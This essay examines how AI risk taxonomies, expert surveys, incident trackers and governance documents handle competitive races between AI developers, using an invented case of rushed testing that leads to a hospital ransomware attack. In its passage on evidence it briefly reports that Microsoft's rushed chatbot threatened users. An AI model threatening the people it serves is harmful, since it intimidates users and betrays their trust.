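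The scenario may also have made the race look easier to mitigate than it is, because it assumes that organizations and governments act. For most risks, this leaves open whether their efforts work, but the main difficulty in a race is getting rivals to make the effort at all. In the earlier example of two developers, each could earn more by testing briefly, whatever its rival did. An expert who assumed that both would test fully would have ignored the incentive that causes the race.

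The word "cost-effective" adds to the uncertainty, because full testing was cost-effective for the two developers together but not for either alone. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on particular numbers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. So the 7 percent is best understood as an estimate of the danger if rivals became more careful, not a forecast that they will.

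### Whom did the experts hold responsible?

Experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public usually had ratings of 2 or 3, although experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

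The definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. These can differ greatly in a race. A leading developer helps cause the race and arguably ought to help end it, but it can't make a rival slow down. A government may have done less to cause a corporate race but has more power to stop one within its borders. Since experts gave only one score, they could have given a company a 5 because it was to blame or because it could fix the problem.

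Comments from the panel suggest that governments might struggle too. One expert thought that only governments could efficiently defuse a race, particularly an international one. Another considered them highly vulnerable to a race, because it leads large AI companies to lobby for deregulation and because political shifts can redirect the public bodies that study AI safety. A third said that governance failure directly causes racing. If all three are right, racing weakens the institutions most able to restrain it, which accelerates the race further.

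Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that developers under competitive pressure may press for weaker rules or replace them with self-regulation, so the two groups that experts hold most responsible could fail together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's online summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that competitive dynamics cross borders while most current laws apply within one country.

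### Why do incident records seldom mention haste?

Counts of past incidents are an alternative to experts' guesses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tracks reported AI incidents and sorts them by area of risk, cause, type and severity of harm, people affected and alleged developer, among other things. A count of the incidents under competitive dynamics would mostly measure how often somebody identified a race as the main problem, which is probably much rarer than a race contributing to harm.

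An incident usually enters the public record because someone was hurt, cheated or embarrassed. Early reports describe what the system did but seldom explain why a manager approved it, because the evidence is in internal messages and meetings that companies have good reasons to keep private. The role of Uber's engineers in the 2018 crash became public only through an investigation. Anyone classifying the crash in its first week would probably have called it a technical failure, and many incidents are never investigated.

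Even complete records might not show what caused a single incident. In the two-developer example, a release had a 5 percent chance of causing severe harm after short testing and a 1 percent chance after full testing. Among 100 such releases, about five would cause severe harm after short testing and about one after full testing. Short testing would account for about four of the five, but nobody could tell which four, and each would look like an ordinary failure.

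Medical researchers have the same problem with smoking. A doctor often can't prove that cigarettes caused a particular patient's lung cancer, so researchers compare smokers with non-smokers. A similar study of AI would compare incidents at developers under more and less competitive pressure, or releases with long and short testing periods. It would also have to allow for the number of users, because a popular model will have more reported incidents even if it is safer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative doesn't list testing time among the tracker's categories, so a researcher would have to collect it separately.

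Incident records are even less useful for checking the panel's estimate of catastrophe. If the 16.6 percent estimate were right and the danger stayed constant over the five years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the first year would still be 96 percent. A year without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the experts' estimate was too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative instructs AI assistants that answer questions about its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

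### What can a count of laws and policies show?

The same group's governance map records the risks that laws, standards and other documents cover, along with details such as each document's jurisdiction and legal status. A count from this map measures how much attention the documents give to a risk, not whether they reduce it.

Mentions of competition can easily be a poor guide to whether a document tries to address it. The EU Code of Practice has no entry for a race, but its measures on evaluations make rushed testing harder. A coder who looked for competition by name would miss them. A national strategy for winning the AI race would mention competition repeatedly and could make it worse. Whether that strategy counts as covering the risk depends on whether the coder looks for mentions of competition or for attempts to address it.

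The number of documents is also a poor measure of their reach. Suppose fifty countries each pass a law that bars domestic developers from neglecting safety, while the United States and China sign one treaty that binds the leading developers in both. The laws would add fifty documents to the count and the treaty only one, but the treaty would probably do more to curb the race. Filtering by legal status would help separate binding rules from voluntary ones, but a user would still have to judge which developers each rule covers.

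The collection of governance documents may also not accurately represent AI governance worldwide, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*. The Navigator shows the literature, incidents and governance documents for any subdomain in one place, but its designers deliberately restrict the comparisons it offers between these three sources.

That restraint is particularly sensible for competitive dynamics. Incidents caused by haste could be listed under fraud, cyberattacks or system failures, so a high severity rating beside a small number of incidents does not show that experts exaggerated the danger. Nor does a small number of governance documents show that governments have ignored the race, since a general duty to test models could restrain it without mentioning rivals.

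## Why do the schemes file the same race in different places?

Suppose a developer is about to start six weeks of safety tests on a new model when it hears that a rival will release next week. It tests for only two weeks, so it releases one week after the rival instead of five. The skipped tests would have revealed a flaw in the model's filter against harmful requests. A criminal finds the flaw, uses the model to write ransomware, and attacks a hospital, which has to cancel operations and turn ambulances away.

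The table shows where this invented event would probably fall in six schemes. Several of them cover only large-scale harm, so the table assumes that the criminal attacks enough hospitals to qualify.

| Scheme | The attack | The haste | What goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 overview from the Center for AI Safety | Malicious use | AI race, possibly also organizational risks | How much each cause contributed |
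| MIT repository | Cyberattacks (4.2) | Competitive dynamics (6.4), as a separate risk | That the haste led to the attack |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | No entry among the risks, though company incentives are an obstacle to managing them | Which attacks those incentives made more likely |
| Google DeepMind's four areas | Misuse | Structural risks if anywhere, and out of scope | Why the developer stopped testing |
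| Uuk and colleagues | Security, most likely | Dangerous development races, in the table of sources | Which source led to which risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale cyberattacks | No entry, though the short tests may breach its measures on evaluation | The rival's release date |

The schemes mostly agree about the attack. Shah and colleagues illustrate misuse with a similar case, in which an AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. The main complication is that Hendrycks and colleagues, in their 2023 overview, discuss cyberattacks on infrastructure in the chapter on the race. Their example is a Russian military unit that cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015. A criminal's attack on a hospital fits malicious use better, but someone who looked up cyberattacks in the overview could end up in the race chapter for a reason unrelated to haste.

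The schemes differ in how they classify the haste. The EU Code has no entry for it but would probably cover the shortened testing that results. The developer cut testing from six weeks (30 business days) to two (10 business days), and the Code's example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. The developer might therefore have to explain to the AI Office why 10 days were enough, but it could do so without mentioning its rival.

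If the developer had no rival and cut the tests to save money, the attack would stay in the same place in all six schemes. In the 2023 overview, the decision to cut the tests would move from the race to organizational risks. It would no longer belong under competitive dynamics in the MIT repository, and Uuk and colleagues would need a different source for it. Almost nothing would change in the other three schemes, so a developer's motive matters least in those.

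Published comparisons of AI risk taxonomies explain such differences only in general terms. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) attributes them to the research team's priorities, the kind of system and the jurisdiction where it will operate. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), which reviews earlier schemes, notes that authors derive some categories from concepts and others from data. Hendrycks and colleagues worked mainly from concepts, while the MIT team and Uuk and colleagues worked from other people's documents. These accounts aren't specifically about competition, so the five explanations below are inferences from the cases.

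### The sorting principle

Suppose competition leads a developer to rush a model's release, and someone then uses the model to attack a hospital. A scheme that sorts risks by cause should have a place for the rush. One that sorts by harm should record only the attack, and one that sorts by remedy should group the rush with other problems that a developer can't solve alone.

These predictions are right for the 2023 overview, for Uuk and colleagues' separate table of sources and, more loosely, for Google DeepMind's areas. The clearest case is *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. Its geopolitical risk begins with countries racing to develop AI. The hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", the consequence is war, and the event could be anything. The paper calls choosing a hazard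 and an event "less straightforward" here, mainly because the harm is a second-order effect of the race, not a direct result of using AI.

The race therefore comes one step before the hazard, however important it is considered. In the hospital case, the hazard would be a model with a faulty filter, the event would be the criminal's attack, and the consequence would be the cancelled operations. The format has only these three slots, so it would leave out the rival's release date.

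*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists race dynamics separately, as an amplifier, for a similar reason. It states that amplifiers "operate independently of any specific AI capability or failure mode", so they wouldn't fit in a list of capabilities and failures.

The MIT repository is the main exception. Slattery and colleagues put the race in its list of hazards and harms, even though a race is a cause, and its list of causes has no code for it. Gipiškis and colleagues criticized this kind of overlap between causes and effects. The 2025 International AI Safety Report is a partial exception because it listed market concentration as a risk but not the race, although both do much of their harm by making other failures worse.

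Explaining the race's place by a scheme's sorting principle can easily become circular, because a principle inferred from the headings will fit them. The explanation is more convincing when the authors state their principle separately, as Hendrycks and Shah both did with their colleagues. But the authors still chose that principle. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to end AI races the most likely route to an existential catastrophe, so they would hardly have chosen a principle that hid the race. The sorting principle explains a good deal about where the race goes in a scheme, but less about why the authors wanted that kind of scheme.

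### Who is expected to act

The developer in the hospital case could have finished its tests, but only a government or an agreement could have made the rival wait too. If authors list the problems their readers can address, the race should appear in lists written for governments but not in those written for a single developer.

The OECD wrote for governments and listed the race third among its priority risks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each cover only one company, and none lists the race. The EU Code comes from a public body, but its duties fall on individual developers, and it doesn't list the race either. Shah and colleagues explicitly give a focus on individual developers as their reason for setting structural risks aside. *Dimensional Characterization* includes a geopolitical race but notes that managing it depends more on relations between countries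 than on AI development.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency in developers' everyday safety work. The paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. According to the paper, developers typically choose narrow measures, such as content filters, that fit how they already work and that they can often adopt independently. Repairing the faulty filter would be one such measure.

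The checklist by Gipiškis and colleagues doesn't fit the prediction. It is for people who manage the risks of general-purpose models, and it includes competitive pressure. A list for one developer could reasonably include competition as a pressure to guard against, because a company can protect its own testing time even if it can't stop a race.

The International AI Safety Report is harder to explain. Governments asked for it and are its main readers, but no edition lists the race as a risk. The report recommends no policies, so its entries plausibly didn't need to match anyone's powers, though this is an exception added after the fact.

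This explains fairly well why the company policies leave out the race, but not why the MIT team put it among socioeconomic harms, since the same people could have acted on it if it had been filed under AI safety.

### The standard of evidence

A taxonomy limited to risks with strong evidence might leave out the race until someone shows that competition has harmed people through AI, while one that includes any proposed risk would list it as soon as someone suggests it. The race should also become more prominent as the evidence improves.

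Uuk and colleagues, like the MIT team, recorded what earlier documents contained and did not require proof that a race had caused harm.

Most of the evidence from AI companies concerns their haste, not its effects. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023. In an internal email, a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. This is strong evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry, but it doesn't show that a slower release would have prevented the threats. The hospital case rests on the assumption that longer tests would have caught the flaw. To find out in a real case, someone would have to rerun the skipped tests on the same version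 of the model.

The rest of the prediction fits the reports poorly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had more evidence about competition than the interim edition but moved the subject out of its chapter on risks. Both editions list loss of control as a risk, though they call it hypothetical.

Weak evidence also doesn't explain why Google DeepMind left out structural risks. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause it. The researchers defer more speculative risks and concentrate on those whose required capabilities they can foresee. But a race between companies requires no new capability, and they give other reasons for leaving out structural risks. Standards of evidence probably affect how firmly authors describe the race more than where they classify it.

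### Inheritance from an earlier taxonomy

Most authors build on earlier work. If they take most of their categories from it, schemes that share a source should classify the race in the same way. Comparing the 2023 overview with the MIT repository's list of causes is a useful test, because both draw on the same work by Roman Yampolskiy.

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015; Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2016 workshop version) was, he believed, the first systematic attempt to classify the pathways to malevolent AI. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) summarizes the likelier pathways as deliberate action by unethical people, side effects of poor design, and "environment", which covers "miscellaneous cases related to the impact of the surroundings of the system". That summary doesn't mention competition between developers.

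Both schemes draw on the same earlier taxonomy, but they place the race differently. Hendrycks and colleagues relabelled its category for miscellaneous cases "environmental/structural" and used it for the race, the risk that worried them most. The MIT team merged "environmental" into "other". In the hospital case, the developer's haste would therefore come under one of the four main headings in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview but have no code of its own in the MIT list.

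Inheritance is a much better explanation for the MIT repository's other list. That list started from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language-model risks, which had no entry for a race, so the team added one under a heading from that taxonomy.

The lack of a category for the race may be common. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm* reports that taxonomies of AI harm roughly agree on their main groups, which include misinformation, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. These three closely match areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, and the paper cites two of that team's publications among its examples. Anyone who starts from such a list will have to add the race or leave it out. The agreement doesn't prove that the other taxonomies derive from Weidinger's, though, because separate teams might reach similar groups by looking at the same harms.

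Google DeepMind took the term "structural" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but its section on structural risks leaves out the competitive pressure behind their main example, Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash.

### The authors' institutional interests

A company that develops AI might prefer a risk taxonomy that leaves out its own haste. François and colleagues acknowledge more generally that existing taxonomies "are biased and likely overrepresent the perspectives of AI system developers", though they don't measure the bias.

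Some of the gaps they describe resemble those in the hospital table. They object that safety work focuses too much on individual users and too little on companies that deploy AI on a large scale. They also want more attention to people who are affected by a system but don't use it, like the hospital's patients. They compare this with car safety, where a standard can protect mainly the driver or also protect pedestrians, and a design that appeals to buyers may endanger others on the road.

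However, François and colleagues left much of this out of their main scope. They wanted to help developers who build products with open models, so they started from existing taxonomies. They listed failures from premature deployment as a subject for further research and left accountability for another time. Their group included employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, but also academics and members of civil society organizations. Open critics of the developers' perspective can evidently leave out similar subjects for practical reasons.

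The other cases give mixed support to the suspicion that companies play down the race. The three company policies fit it, especially where they let a company relax its duties because of a rival's behaviour. But the EU Code also has no entry for the race, even though the European Commission doesn't sell AI models. The International AI Safety Report described competitive pressure more firmly in 2025, after companies had joined its reviewers, so if they wanted to play it down, they had little success.

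Self-interest could also explain either including the race or omitting it, so neither choice is evidence of self-interest. A developer could leave the race out to avoid blame, or emphasize it to justify its own speed by pointing to careless rivals. A safety organization that wants regulation has a reason to make the race prominent.

Google DeepMind may have set structural risks aside to avoid blame for its part in a race, or its researchers may have been stating the limits of technical work. The omission is weak evidence of blame avoidance, because most developers would leave structural risks out of a technical paper whether or not they wanted to avoid blame. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of developers who wanted to avoid blame would omit them, and 70 percent of other developers would too. If both motives seemed equally likely beforehand, the omission would raise the chance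 of blame avoidance from 50 to 53 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.5).

Better evidence of blame avoidance would be an early draft with an entry for the race that managers then removed, or a pattern of leaving out only the subjects that embarrass the company. Shah and colleagues don't show that pattern. They kept misalignment, a fault in a developer's own product, and warned that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. This slightly favours the technical interpretation, but the two could both be true, since researchers may have sincere technical reasons to leave out a subject that their employer is glad not to discuss.

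### Do categories change what people notice?

Where a taxonomy places competition would matter less if people noticed what a list left out. Psychologists have tested whether people notice such omissions using fault trees, which are diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people different trees for the event "a car fails to start".

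People were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out, according to the abstract of *Fault Trees*. Adding detail had only small effects. But when the researchers split one branch into two, people considered that kind of fault more important.

If AI risk lists work the same way, an official whose list omits competition might explain the hospital attack entirely by the criminal and the faulty filter, without feeling that anything was missing. The number of entries could matter too. Uuk and colleagues list four sources of risk that involve competition, while the MIT repository has one subdomain for it. Readers of the two might judge competition differently even if the authors were equally worried about it.

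A later study looked at why people underestimate missing causes. When researchers remove branches from a fault tree, people should move the missing probability to the branch called "all other", but they don't move all of it. Suppose people consider competition responsible for 15 percent of serious AI incidents and "all other" causes for 5 percent. If competition disappears from the list, "all other" should rise to 20 percent. If it rises only to 10, the remaining 10 points go to causes such as criminals and faulty filters, although nothing about those causes has changed. (These figures are invented.)

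Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may not think of causes they can't see (availability), they may not know which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or the story that comes with the tree may affect their answers (credibility). They found that availability was a broad threat to people's estimates and that ambiguity added to the problem. Ambiguity could be especially troublesome for competition, because the developer's haste fits several headings even within one scheme.

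These experiments show that categories can influence judgement, but not that they do so in AI policy. An official may spend months on a subject, talk to people who disagree with them and consult several lists. That should make an omission easier to notice, although lists based on the same earlier list may all omit the same thing.

The closest experiment on AI is *Farsight* (2024), which tested a tool that shows people possible harms while they design an AI application. The researchers recruited 42 people, partly through contacts at Google. Each participant first listed the harms that an email summarizer might cause, then used one of three aids on a different task, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer without help. Two of the aids were versions of the Farsight tool, which generates examples of uses, affected people and harms. The third was a written guide that combined a Microsoft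 procedure with Renee Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of 20 harm categories in five groups.

| Aid | Average change in the number of harms listed |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, a simpler version | +3.00 |
| Guide with the harm taxonomy | −0.14 |

The guide didn't help people list more harms, and none of the aids significantly changed how likely or severe raters judged the harms to be. The last result is rather uncertain because the raters agreed only slightly with one another.

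All three aids changed how participants searched for harms. At first, most started from ways the system could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use it and for what purpose. Many people who used the guide described its taxonomy as a "mental checklist" that gave them words for thinking about harms. Farsight also led more people to consider how one harm could cause another, the kind of link that would connect a rushed release to a hospital attack.

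This is direct evidence that structured aids can steer the attention of people who build AI applications. But only 14 people used each aid at that stage, and the whole session lasted 60 or 90 minutes. The guide included a procedure as well as a taxonomy, and the researchers didn't try to separate the effects of the two. Each task also concerned a single application, so the tasks couldn't show whether people would notice a race between developers. One participant did point out that developers have few incentives to think about harms, but said this in an interview about what made the task difficult, not in a list of harms.

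One expert in the MIT survey told Saeri and colleagues about changing their scores for competition in response to other people's arguments, not to its position in a taxonomy. One comment can't show how common such changes are, but it suggests that people may give competition more weight once somebody has linked it to severe harms.

Moving competition from one heading to another may change what governments or companies do, but this is still only a supposition. Researchers could test it by giving officials the hospital case and one of three lists, then asking what they would do. One list would include competition as a risk, another would include it as an amplifier, and the third would leave it out. The list would have made a practical difference if officials given the third version mostly proposed better filters and tougher penalties for hackers, while the others proposed a minimum testing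 period for every developer.
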